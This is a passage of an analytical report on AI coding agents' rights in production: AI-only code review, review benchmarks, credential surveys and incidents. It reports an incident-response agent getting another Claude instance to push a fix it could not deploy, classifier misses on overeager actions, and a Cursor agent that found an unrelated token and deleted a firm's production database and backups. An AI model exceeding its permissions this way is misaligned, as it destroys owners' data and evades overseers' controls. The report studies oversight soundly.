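The share of code that Claude writes is an even poorer measure of the rights granted to agents, because a team could write all of its code with agents and still have people approve every line. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May, and adds that engineers still reviewed the changes and decided what to merge. In *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fung, head of engineering for Claude Code, says she could not recall seeing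 a commit made without Claude's help in the previous four months.

The accounts seem to differ on who approves changes. Clinton says engineers own "final approval", but under the process in the October post, low-risk changes can merge without human approval. Clinton also describes automated approvals and code that Claude has both reviewed and merged, so he can't mean that a person approves every change. He probably means that people remain answerable for the process. He says people must still approve everything in some codebases, which may have stricter rules than the Claude Code team's.

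The accounts may differ in emphasis because they are written for different readers. Clinton is advising heads of security, who must satisfy auditors and will want to hear that people are in charge. Osmani, Lunt and Wang are writing for developers who are tired of waiting for reviews. Both accounts could accurately describe the same system.

Anthropic also changed its position over the year, sooner for some of its own code than for its customers. When it launched Code Review in March, it wrote that approving a pull request was "still a human call". In June, Fung listed "Humans review everything" among the old habits her team had replaced, and said people there now reviewed where expertise mattered, such as in security-sensitive code. By July, Wu was saying that the team wanted to reach a point where people didn't need to be in the loop.

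Anthropic still tells customers who need separation of duties to require a person's approval. By that standard, the Claude Code team's low-risk tier lacks separation of duties. The difference may be reasonable, because customers such as banks have obligations that the maker of a coding tool may not. But a customer who copied Anthropic's practice instead of following its advice could fail an audit.

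### What sampling can catch

When no person approves a change, Anthropic relies on the logs and risk-weighted samples that Clinton describes. It also starts new AI reviewers in shadow mode, and its security team tries to get malicious changes past them.

The number of mistakes a sample can catch depends on its size and on how common mistakes are. If AI alone approved 7,500 of the monorepo's 30,000 daily changes, and one in a thousand of those approvals was a mistake, Anthropic would merge seven or eight bad changes a day. People checking a random 1% of the approvals would come across a bad change about once every two weeks. Weighting the sample towards risky changes would improve the odds, but sampling would still be much better at revealing that a reviewer has become unreliable than at stopping any particular bad change.

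Anthropic has also reduced human review at the design stage. Its security staff used to assess each project's design before anyone wrote the code. Claude now does much of that assessment, and teams may approve their own projects if Claude rates the launch as low-risk. A small feature could therefore pass design review on one Claude judgement and merge on several more, and the first person to examine it closely might be an employee who tries it out.

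### The agent that asked another agent

Anthropic's incident-response agent sometimes drafts fixes but can't deploy them. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude instance, on its own initiative, to push a fix, and a human review gate caught it. The agent needed no new permission to make the request because it could already post messages in Slack. Clinton writes that the company learned to draw boundaries around an agent's access and actions rather than trust its instructions.

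Most organisations would list their agents' rights one agent at a time. Such a list would correctly show that the first agent cannot change code and that the second can write code that a person must approve, but not that the first can get code written by asking the second. An agent can act through its own permissions, those of every agent that will act on its messages, and those of any agent that these can message in turn.

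A chat system shared by *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1) possible routes for one agent to ask another for something, which is 20 for five agents and 2,450 for fifty. Most of these requests would be harmless or useless, but a company can't confirm that from a list of permissions. Anthropic has not banned such requests. Clinton says agents now routinely talk to each other on Slack, and that the company logs every message between them.

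The agent's permissions probably didn't change with the upgrade, but the agent began to do something new with them. A company that audits its agents' rights once a year could miss several changes in how the agents use them.

Counting routes into production would be safer than counting agents. For each route, the company would check whether a change could reach production without human involvement, whichever agent started it. In Clinton's example it could not, because a person had to review the fix before it could go in. This might be possible in the Claude Code team's low-risk tier. If an agent with no coding rights asked another agent to correct some wording there, the correction could merge once the automated checks passed. The pull request would probably name only the second agent, and the first agent's request would be in Slack.

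## Tests of whether AI review can replace human review

When a low-risk change to Claude Code merges on automated checks alone, an AI may be its only reviewer. How much the team loses by skipping human review depends on how many mistakes a person would have caught that the AI missed.

Suppose the online shop's agents write 100 defects in a year. Its AI reviewer catches 80 of them, and its human reviewer catches 50. If the AI catches all 50 that the person catches, dropping human review lets through no extra defects. If the two reviewers' catches are unrelated, it lets through about 10 more, because the person would have caught half of the AI's 20 misses. If the person is especially good at finding the defects the AI misses, it could let through all 20. The AI's catch rate is 80% in all three cases, so the shop can't decide whether it still needs human review from that rate alone. The shop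 also needs to know what share of the AI's misses a person would catch, and none of the tests below measures that directly.

### Merge rates under AI-only review

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared AI-only with human-only review of the agents' pull requests in AIDev. They found 3,109 pull requests with at least one review comment from a person or a review bot. In 2,456 of these, reviewers had only commented, without formally approving the change or asking for revisions. Those divide as follows, with the three mixed groups combined:

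| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review bots only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Both | 999 | 63.3% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that review bots can't effectively replace people, though they warn that correlation is not causation. The 23-point gap is far too large to be chance, but it may have little to do with the quality of the reviews. Bots comment on whatever arrives, while maintainers comment mostly on changes that seem worth the trouble, which are also the most likely to merge. If a maintainer has lost interest in a project, its pull requests will get bot comments and then no further attention, which would help explain why the bot-only group has twice the share still open.

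Merge rate is also an odd measure of a reviewer, because catching serious bugs in every bad change might lower it a great deal, while never objecting would not lower it at all. The bots in this dataset could only comment, so a person still had to decide to merge each of the 127 bot-reviewed changes that were merged.

The study's second measure is the share of useful comments, meaning those that raise something important. Chowdhury and colleagues searched for keywords about matters such as crashes, security flaws and poor performance, then checked the matches by hand. In 59 of the 98 bot-only pull requests that closed without merging (60.2%), no more than about 30% of the comments were useful. They didn't score the merged pull requests, so we can't tell whether the comments there were any better, or conclude that poor comments led people to abandon changes.

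Keywords can also misclassify useful comments. "This rejects postcodes with a space" would be useful to the shop, but it might count as noise. GitHub's Advanced Security bot, the most frequent in the sample, appeared on 36 of the 98 pull requests and scored only 27.6%, even though the measure treats security problems as useful. Either most of its alerts were trivial or the keywords missed them. An earlier analysis that Chowdhury and colleagues cite gives better evidence that developers found the bots unhelpful. In that analysis, developers acted on 60% of human comments but on between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from review bots.

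### What ReviewBench measures

A benchmark can avoid the selection problem by giving every reviewer the same changes. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) introduced one for GitHub, *ReviewBench*, on 5 October. It has 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026). GitHub built the answer key by gathering possible problems from human reviewers, later corrections to the code, analysis tools and AI models, then merging duplicates and judging the rest against shared criteria.

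The main score is recall, the share of known issues that a reviewer finds. Precision, the share of its findings that are real, is a separate score. A reviewer may find a real problem that isn't on the list of known issues, so an AI judge assesses the extra findings to produce a second set of scores.

GitHub has since used the benchmark to test combinations of models. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that, at a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in the benchmark's answer key and missed about a third. The best arrangement of a single model caught 61.3%.

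GitHub's figures from real pull requests are similar:

| Copilot review tier | How it works | Issues caught | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four reviewers vote | 57% | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three reviewers, and a fourth checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight reviewers on three models, and another checks and combines their findings | 67% | $7.90 |

The Max tier costs about forty times as much as Lite, and its catch rate is ten points higher. The comparison is rough because GitHub tested Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, but tested the cheaper tiers on 1.4 million pull requests, including some from outside the two companies. Still, we would expect a larger gain at that price if additional reviewers and models were steadily catching what the others missed.

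These catch rates probably overstate the share of bugs the reviewers find, because an answer key can't include a bug that nobody has noticed. GitHub partly addresses this by including later corrections, some of which fix bugs that every reviewer missed. But for live pull requests, GitHub measures recall by how much additional human review a change still needs. If Copilot and the human reviewer both miss a bug, that method presumably counts the review as complete. It would therefore leave out the failures that matter most to a firm that wants to know whether its AI reviewer misses the same bugs that people do.

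ReviewBench also contains a smaller share of tiny, single-file changes than GitHub as a whole. Its designers sensibly chose substantial pull requests, where review matters most. But most firms that let AI approve code begin with small, simple changes. The AI's catch rate on those could be higher, or lower if the few bugs they contain are subtle.

### A good commenter may be a poor approver

Most AI reviewers began as tools for writing comments, and developers soon ignore a tool that raises false alarms. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* explains that the company first aimed for thoroughness, then for "high-signal feedback" after learning that developers value it more. Anthropic reported in March that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, according to Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests* (2026).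 That figure measures precision, and a reviewer could achieve it by reporting only the most obvious bug in each change.

An approver has the opposite priorities. A false alarm makes a person spend ten minutes on a harmless change, but a missed bug may go live.

Requiring AI reviewers to agree can reduce false alarms, but it also filters out real bugs. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of catching a certain bug, and their chances are independent. At least one of them will catch it 93.6% of the time, but at least two will catch it only 64.8% of the time, so a rule that requires two votes does little better than a single reviewer. The rule also rejects any bug that only one reviewer can see. Copilot's Lite tier uses this kind of voting, as does the review process that Anthropic uses for Claude Code. In Copilot's Balanced and Max tiers, an additional reviewer checks the findings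 instead, and it can open other files. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app might crash when a product was missing, and the additional reviewer found that a separate file already handled the case.

A firm using the same system to approve changes could instead send a change to a person whenever any one reviewer objects. This would produce more false alarms, but each would lead only to the human review that the change would have had anyway.

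### When two reviewers miss the same things

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss the same defects, 20% get through, as many as with one reviewer. In general, when each misses a share *m*, the share that gets past both is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*), where *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* at 20% and *r* at 0.5, 12% get through, three times as many as a firm would expect if it assumed independence.

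Any two reviewers, human or AI, will tend to miss some of the same bugs because some bugs are hard for everybody. The worry about AI is that copies of one model, or models with similar training, may miss the same bugs much more often than two colleagues do.

GitHub's pair of models gives a rough idea of how often two models miss the same bugs. Two independent reviewers would catch 66.2% between them if each caught only about 42% alone. Each model very likely catches more than that on half of the $3 budget, since Lite finds 57% of issues for $0.19, though that figure comes from different pull requests and includes less serious issues. So the two models probably miss the same bugs more often than they would by chance. Filtering may explain part of the shortfall, if the combined review dropped a bug that one model had found.

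An AI reviewer that catches 80% of defects in code from many sources may catch a smaller share when the same model wrote the code. An agent has usually tested and reread its change before it opens a pull request, so the remaining defects are ones the model has already missed.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) is the closest evidence here on whether models share weaknesses, but it tests writing code, not reviewing it. It contains 600 programming tasks, chosen because several models had failed on them with the same class of defect. Claude, which had no part in the selection, produced that class of defect on 62.8% of the tasks. Models from different companies therefore seem to make similar mistakes.

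It is harder to say how much of this is specific to AI. Some of the tasks may be easy to get wrong, for people as well as models. The human-written solutions contained vulnerabilities on 22.7% of the tasks, compared with 30.2% for Claude's, and the difference was clear in Python but not in Java. A model may also recognise a flaw when asked to look for one, even if it would have written the same flaw itself. The study makes it more plausible that models miss the same flaws in review, but it does not show that they do.

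### Separate contexts, narrow roles and second models

Anthropic's answer to this worry is that its reviewing agents each start with a fresh context and a narrow task. An agent that has spent an hour on the postcode fix already assumes that stored addresses never contain tabs. A second agent that sees only the changed lines starts without that assumption.

*OpenCodeReview*, which describes an open-source review tool from the Chinese company Alibaba, offers some support for this. Checking the first agent's comments in a separate context improved precision, meaning fewer false alarms, while preserving recall, meaning the tool still found about as many real problems. On 200 real pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments, the tool scored up to 25.1% on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 11.6% for the same model running in Claude Code. The way engineers organise a review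 can evidently matter a great deal. But a firm that wants to drop its human reviewers needs fewer missed problems, and the separate check only reduced false alarms.

Anthropic has evidence from a related task. Claude Code normally asks its user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. In auto mode, a classifier built on Claude instead decides whether to allow the riskier actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a bad action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier performed worse on a test set of overeager actions when engineers put that material back. This was a direct test of hiding the author's reasoning from the checker, although the checker was judging commands and not code.

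There is less evidence for using review bots in narrow roles. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend them for specific checks, such as security, and cite a specialised bot whose comments were all useful, but that bot had commented on only one pull request in the sample. Two other specialised bots scored 20% and 25% on the same measure.

Using a model from another developer seems the most natural way to avoid shared weaknesses. In April, GitHub released a feature called Rubber Duck, in which GPT-5.4 criticises a Claude model's work in progress. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026), adding it to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and Opus, a larger Claude model, on a coding benchmark, but on long tasks that touched several files the score rose by only 3.8%. Rubber Duck did catch real errors. In one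 case, three files were still reading data from a place where the new code no longer stored it, which would have broken the email confirmation page for users.

The $3 test on ReviewBench comes closest to the comparison missing from paddo's logs, between adding a second model and having the same model review more. Adding the second model gained about five points on critical bugs. That is worthwhile at no extra cost, but the small gain suggests that the two leading models miss mostly the same bugs.

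### How well people review

All of this would count heavily against AI approval if human reviewers caught nearly everything. In March, Kumar (2026, *SWE-PRBench*) gave eight leading models the changed lines from pull requests in a set of 350 and found that they detected only 15% to 31% of the issues that people had flagged. He concludes that AI review remains far below the level of human experts.

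The comparison is unfair to the models in two ways. They saw only the changed lines, whereas a colleague can look at the rest of the code. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review*, had already criticised earlier benchmarks for leaving out that context. More importantly, the answer key comes from the original reviewers' comments, so those reviewers automatically score 100%. A fairer baseline would be the score of a second person who reviewed the same changes without seeing the first person's comments. That person would surely not raise all the same points.

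An experiment by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, suggests how much human reviewers disagree. Four maintainers of three open-source projects judged 296 AI-written changes, along with human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the merged human changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Standards may have risen since the original merges, but a good part of the other 32% was probably inconsistency. One maintainer's approval is therefore less reliable than a branch rule that requires it implies. However, the result shows only that people reject acceptable code, and doesn't measure how often they approve bad code.

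METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed automated tests, but this result is now mainly of historical interest. The newest models it covered were Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR also noted that the models had one attempt each, while people usually revise after feedback, and that better prompting could probably fix many of the faults. GitHub has since switched to reviewers built on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and several companies have reported very low revert rates for low-risk changes that AI approved. However, some of the changes that maintainers rejected had passed every test without fixing the problem, which still matters for any firm that relies on required tests.

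A better test of human review would plant known errors and count how many of them reviewers accept. An experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), came close to this. In it, 385 developers each decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The researchers varied the revision's complexity and whether its label named a person or an AI as the author. The label made no clear difference, but greater complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

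Human approval of a complicated change offers less protection than human approval of a simple one. This is a problem for firms that sort changes by risk, because they send people the changes that are hardest to judge. The policy may still be right, since the AI might do worse than people on those changes, and people might do better when they aren't tired from approving minor changes such as spelling corrections.

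Developers say they are more cautious with agents' code than with people's. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in people's. When some doubt remained, 43.9% said they would block approval of an AI's change, compared with 19.4% for a person's. Their behavior may not match what they report. Singh and colleagues found no clear effect of the AI label on actual decisions, and the January study cited in GitHub's review guide found that reviewers felt better about approving agents' code.

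Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and it describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying attention. The high acceptance rate suggests approval by habit but doesn't prove it, because if only five of every 1,000 proposed actions were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still accept 99.5% of them. To measure attention, Anthropic would have to report how many dangerous actions users refuse.

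A classifier that can replace human approval wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier works in two stages, which show the same trade-off as code review. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage reduces the interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through.

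In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", and the classifier took that as permission to overwrite the branch's history. People might judge this better, since they know what they meant. But we can't tell from the 52 cases. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

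Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully read each one. It advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier on high-stakes infrastructure. The incidents that led to the work include attempts to change the structure of a production database, which involved no pull request where a reviewer could have objected.

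## Production credentials and unreviewed code in surveys of firms

An agent with a credential for the live database can bypass pull requests, so how much freedom a firm's agents have depends on which credentials they can use as well as who approves their code. Several surveys in 2026 asked about this, many of them funded by companies that sell security products. Their figures are hard to use, partly because of the wording of the questions and partly because many firms never decided to give their agents production access.

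### Four routes to a credential

An agent can come to hold production access in four ways:

1. It runs under a developer's account. Someone at the online shop logs in to the production database to look something up, then starts a coding agent in the same terminal. The agent's commands now carry that person's permissions.
2. It has its own service identity. An administrator creates an account for the agent and chooses what it may do.
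3. It uses secrets stored in the CI system. A pipeline that deploys code needs keys to the production servers. An agent that runs as one of the pipeline's jobs, or can edit the files that define them, may be able to use the same keys.
4. It finds a token within reach, for example in an old script or a configuration file.

Only the service identity requires someone to decide what the agent may do. Anthropic made such a decision when it let its incident-response agent read production logs but not change code. A firm with deployment keys in its CI system decided to let the pipeline deploy, but perhaps years before it used agents. Nobody makes such a decision when an agent finds a token by chance. Kaplan, in *How a Long-Lived API Credential Let an AI Agent Delete Production Data*, reports that this happened at the software firm PocketOS, where a key for managing web domains could also delete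 stored data.

How an agent got access affects what we can infer from that access. If the agent used a forgotten key, its access is evidence of how well the firm manages credentials, but not of how much the firm trusts agents.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, asked firms which identities their agents use. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 52% named an application or workload identity, 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity. Respondents could choose several answers, and 12% were unsure. An agent that uses a shared service account has permissions that someone chose, but they may have been chosen for another program, such as a backup script. The list of answers omits stray tokens, which a survey could hardly measure because a firm that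 knew about one would presumably remove it.

### What a credential permits

A credential can limit which actions its holder may take, on which systems, and for how long. For the postcode fix, the shop could give its agent a token that expires in an hour and only lets it read addresses from a test copy of the database. It could instead give the agent an administrator's key, which would let it read, write and delete everything in production until somebody cancels the key.

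Narrow access takes more work. Half of respondents in the CSA survey said setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent took a day or more. Some services may not offer narrow access at all. Okta's *Survey* on agent security urges software makers to let customers limit an agent to particular tasks and resources, rather than offer only "all-or-nothing" keys.

Read access is much safer than write access, but an agent that can only read a shop's database could still copy customers' addresses into a chat. It could also read any passwords stored there and use them to gain write access.

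Short-lived credentials help mainly against stray tokens, which will probably have expired by the time an agent finds them. An expiry time of one hour does little to restrain an agent whose token is still valid, because it can delete a database in seconds.

Few firms seem to replace credentials often. In the CSA survey, 20% said that agents' credentials changed continuously or with each use, 9% said rarely or never, and 33% didn't know. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked about all non-human credentials, including those of ordinary programs. *2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) reports that only 8% of organisations replace more than three-quarters of these every 90 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* says instead that 92% fail to replace machine credentials on a 90-day cycle, but that figure would include a firm that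 replaces 70% of them on time, and apparently also the 15% of firms that don't know their rate.

### Claude in Intercom's production console

Intercom, whose AI approves about a fifth of the pull requests in its main application, has also deliberately let Claude query its production systems. *Brian Scanlan*, an On Rails podcast episode recorded in mid-April 2026 with a senior principal engineer at the company, describes how this began. Intercom's engineers have a console that runs code in Ruby, the main application's language, inside the live system. Scanlan noticed he was copying text between Claude and the console, so he had Claude build a tool that connects the two.

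When an employee asks a question in plain words, Claude writes Ruby code and sends it to the tool, which checks the code, runs it in production, returns the result and adds an entry to an audit trail. Scanlan found that the tool's top five users were all non-engineers. Some managers had run fairly complex code in production without realising it.

Claude could not change production data through this tool in April, according to Scanlan, who added "I think". Intercom doesn't object to write access in principle, but nobody had asked for it. If people needed to make the same change repeatedly, Scanlan would rather build a separate function that checks its inputs. The tool therefore gives Claude access to production but not write rights.

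Scanlan mentions checks on the code and older safeguards in the console but doesn't say which of them would stop a write, so it is less clear how firmly the tool prevents writes. A database account without write permission would refuse every change, however Claude wrote the code, but a check that searches the code for forbidden commands could miss one because Ruby offers many ways to do the same thing.

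He argues that very little can go wrong with read-only access and that these employees could already see the data, but acknowledges that they now use it more often and that their laptops hold more credentials and open sessions than before. Intercom's principle is that an agent should be able to do whatever its user can do on a laptop, so an agent that runs as a developer inherits those sessions as a matter of policy, which at many firms would happen by accident.

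### The 74% and the missing 22%

Baron's best-known figures, which seem to show excessive access almost everywhere, come from an online survey that CSA ran in January 2026. It received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. In it, 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than necessary to complete their tasks (21% strongly and 53% somewhat).

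A respondent could somewhat agree with that statement without having checked any permissions, and people tend to agree with survey statements. Kaplan, Aembit's director of content marketing, writes that 74% of organisations "reported" excess access, which sounds more like an audit finding than an opinion.

Cloud Security Alliance's headline *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) also leaves out a qualifier. Only 32% of respondents could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's, and the headline includes everyone else among those who cannot do so clearly. But 69% also agreed they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it.

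The survey's factual questions are more useful. When CSA asked how firms usually determine an agent's access, 23% said the agent uses the permissions of the person making the request, and only 18% said it has its own. Another 11% rely on a shared account, 4% don't explicitly limit access, and 16% don't know. Agents interact with CI or development pipelines at 35% of organisations and with cloud infrastructure at 44%, though an agent that only reads test logs would count as interacting.

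A related claim, that only about 22% of teams manage agents' credentials in privileged-access systems, seems to have no survey behind it. These systems store powerful credentials, lend them out for a task and record their use. Two survey results are close to that figure. In the CSA survey, 22% said they apply their access-control framework to agents very consistently. The Nexus Guard's *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity* reports that, in an AGAT Software survey of over 900 executives and practitioners, 21.9% treat agents as independent entities with their own access. A firm could do either without owning a privileged-access system.

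### Shared credentials, from 21% to 69%

If several agents use one key, the firm may be unable to tell which one deleted a database table. The reported share of firms in this position varies so widely that differences in question wording must explain much of the variation.

The highest figure, 69%, comes from the technology news site VentureBeat. Its *69% of enterprises deploy AI agents with shared credentials* (2026) also reports that 32% of firms surveyed give each agent its own limited identity. The two shares add up to about 100%, so the 69% probably includes firms where only a few agents share credentials. AInauten's *Studie zeigt Sicherheitslücke bei AI-Agenten* points out that the sample was small, at 107 enterprises.

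AGAT found that 45.6% of technical teams rely on shared keys when one agent connects to another. The Nexus Guard's title changes this to 45.6% of agents. CSA found that agents use a shared or generic service account at 43% of firms, perhaps alongside other arrangements. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of heads of security, only 21% of organisations use shared credentials or broad service accounts to govern agents' access. Heads of security may well describe the official arrangement and leave out informal ones, such as a key that two developers share in a chat.

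### "In production", "production access" and "without approval"

Intercom shows how easily these phrases can mislead. In April 2026, it could truthfully have given four different answers:

| Question | Intercom's answer |
|---|---|
| Do you use agents for production code? | Yes, for well over 90% of the code that changes each day |
| Do your agents have production access? | Yes, to read data |
| Can an agent change production data without approval? | Not through the console tool |
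| Can an agent's code merge without human approval? | Yes, if the AI approver considers it safe |

Surveys mostly ask something like the first question. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, which Anthropic says is based on a survey of over 500 technical leaders, found that 86% of organisations deploy coding agents "for production code". An organisation would count even if its agent drafts the postcode fix and then waits two days for a colleague's approval. But the report also describes most organisations as deploying these agents "in production environments", which a reader could take to mean that the agents operate inside the live system. It also found that 42% trust agents to lead development work "with human oversight", which could mean anything from approving each line to reading a monthly report.

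*The State of Agent DLC 2026* (2026), from Harness, a maker of software delivery tools, uses "in production" in yet another sense, which covers any agent that a company builds and runs, such as one that answers customers. Sapio Research surveyed 700 technology professionals for Harness in July and found that 75% of their organisations had agents in production. But Sapio only accepted large enterprises that had at least reached the trial stage.

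Harness also reports that 11% of organisations have no formal process for promoting "agent changes" to production. These are changes to an agent, such as new instructions, which a person may well have written, so the figure doesn't measure the share of organisations that let agents deploy freely.

Survey questions about approval come closer to measuring whether agents act without human review. In the SANS survey of over 500 security professionals, nearly four in ten organisations required human approval for agents' actions. In the CSA survey, 53% used human approval or review for high-impact or sensitive actions. Agents don't necessarily act freely at the other 47%, which could include firms that bar agents from production and so need no approval step there. A firm that requires approval for refunds but lets agents merge code without it would still count towards the 53%.

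In answer to the same question, 39% of CSA's respondents chose "logging and post-action monitoring only" for high-impact actions. Taken literally, this answer means that nothing at those organisations stops such an action before it happens. But respondents could choose several safeguards, and some may have ignored the word "only".

Digital IT News reports in *2026 State of AI Development Report by OutSystems* that 52% of organisations rely on a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which systems run with less direct oversight while people keep supervisory control. A firm that approves the riskiest actions and watches the rest could belong to both this 52% and CSA's 53%.

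*Why AI Agents Writing Production Code Without Human Review Is a Problem*, a fetchlogic blog post, cites a TGVP report as finding that 37% of enterprise software teams have authorised agents to push changes straight into production pipelines. This second-hand figure is weak evidence without the original question and sample. A change pushed into a pipeline has also not necessarily been released.

A better question would be, "In the past 30 days, did any change written by an AI agent reach production at your organisation before a person had approved it?" It would need separate answers for code and for direct changes to data or infrastructure, and a "don't know" option. People could check the answer because the question is about an event, whereas most of these surveys cover policies and opinions.

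### Surveys of AI-written code

Developers might know better than security staff whether anyone read the code. TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, an opinion piece by a vice-president at Gearset, cites three surveys from 2026, all by companies that sell tools for checking, managing or releasing code.

Developers told Sonar that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code, and 38% said that reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, which suggests that they review it at least sometimes. Gearset's own research on teams that work with Salesforce's business software found that trust in AI was 82% for building a change but 58% for releasing it. That fits with firms being slower to let agents deploy code than write it, although people who trust AI to help with a release may still want to start it themselves.

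In GitLab's survey, 84% of developers and technology buyers said the biggest challenge with AI-generated code is governing it after it is created. This shows concern about unchecked code but doesn't measure how much of it exists. Respondents might give that answer because nobody at their firm reviews agents' work, or because they spend much of their own time reviewing it.

The share of developers who use agents depends on whether experimenting counts as use. In Sonar's *The automation shift*, a survey of more than 1,100 developers, 25% used agentic tools regularly and 39% had begun experimenting with them. The full title combines the two groups into the 64% of developers who "use" these tools. Someone who has only tried an agent briefly is probably not deciding whether it may deploy code.

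### What respondents can't see

Surveys will tend to miss access that nobody approved. A head of security can look up the service accounts her team created, but she is much less likely to know that a developer left a database session open before starting an agent, or that an old key is still in a shared folder. Okta's *Why AI agents must be treated as privileged users* warns that some developers write keys and database passwords directly into an agent's code or configuration.

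In the SANS survey, 5% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation ran agentic AI at all. Confident answers may be less reliable. Harness found that 77% were sure they had a complete inventory of their agents and models, but only 44% used tools that look for unlisted ones. A Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey for Token Security, another vendor of agent security, found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems. The two surveys had different respondents, but their findings are unlikely to both describe the typical large firm.

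Survey answers also depend on the respondent's role. According to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*, executives believe that their companies enforce least privilege, giving each account only the access it needs. Security practitioners disagree. The executives are thinking mainly of people's accounts, while the practitioners also deal with machine accounts.

### Who pays for the questions

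The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has run similar surveys for several identity companies. It published one for Strata Identity in February (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). CSA's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks via NHI* discloses that Oasis Security, like Aembit, paid for a survey and helped write its questions.

The sponsors' interests affect which questions get asked, though they don't make the answers false. A company that sells credential management wants to know how many firms share keys, but has little reason to ask how often an agent merged its own code without anything going wrong. Companies that sell coding tools ask about trust and the effort of review. Neither group has much commercial reason to count changes that no person approved.

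Sponsors can also set a standard that almost everyone will fail. In Axios' *AI security gaps and recommendations revealed in new report from Delinea*, which is sponsored content, 80% of organisations can't "always" understand why an agent performed a privileged action, but few could always explain their colleagues' actions either.

The advice accompanying these surveys often favors a sponsor's product. Strata, which sells an alternative to sharing human credentials with agents, says teams share them because they have no other option. Okta recommends that software makers adopt XAA, a protocol it promotes.

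The SANS survey also had sponsors, but they played no part in its design, data collection or analysis. Greene reports its finding that 73% of organisations use "agentic AI or automations" that require credentials. This figure is hard to interpret because it could include firms whose only automation is a nightly backup script.

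## Incidents that revealed agents' production access

Unapproved access seldom shows up in surveys, but people can discover it when an agent destroys something. Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI coding agents deleted live data or infrastructure at three small organisations whose founders then described the damage publicly. Journalists reported a similar accident at Amazon, which disputes much of their reporting.

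### PocketOS and a token for web domains

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at the hosting company Railway. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run bookings, payments and fleets.

Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, searched for a key that would let it, and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. In a single request that Crane says took nine seconds, the agent used the token to delete the production volume and the backups stored in it.

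Nobody at PocketOS had decided to let an agent delete the database. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that he would never have stored it if he had known what else it could do. The agent's written instructions also included a warning against destructive commands. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor required a person's approval before running each command, which would have been the only chance for someone to refuse.

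Railway could see only part of what happened. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms for the company that the request came with a token for the whole account, and that Railway's API (its interface for programs) carried it out immediately. Only Crane attests to the staging task and the mismatched credential. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer could undo it, but the API had no such delay.

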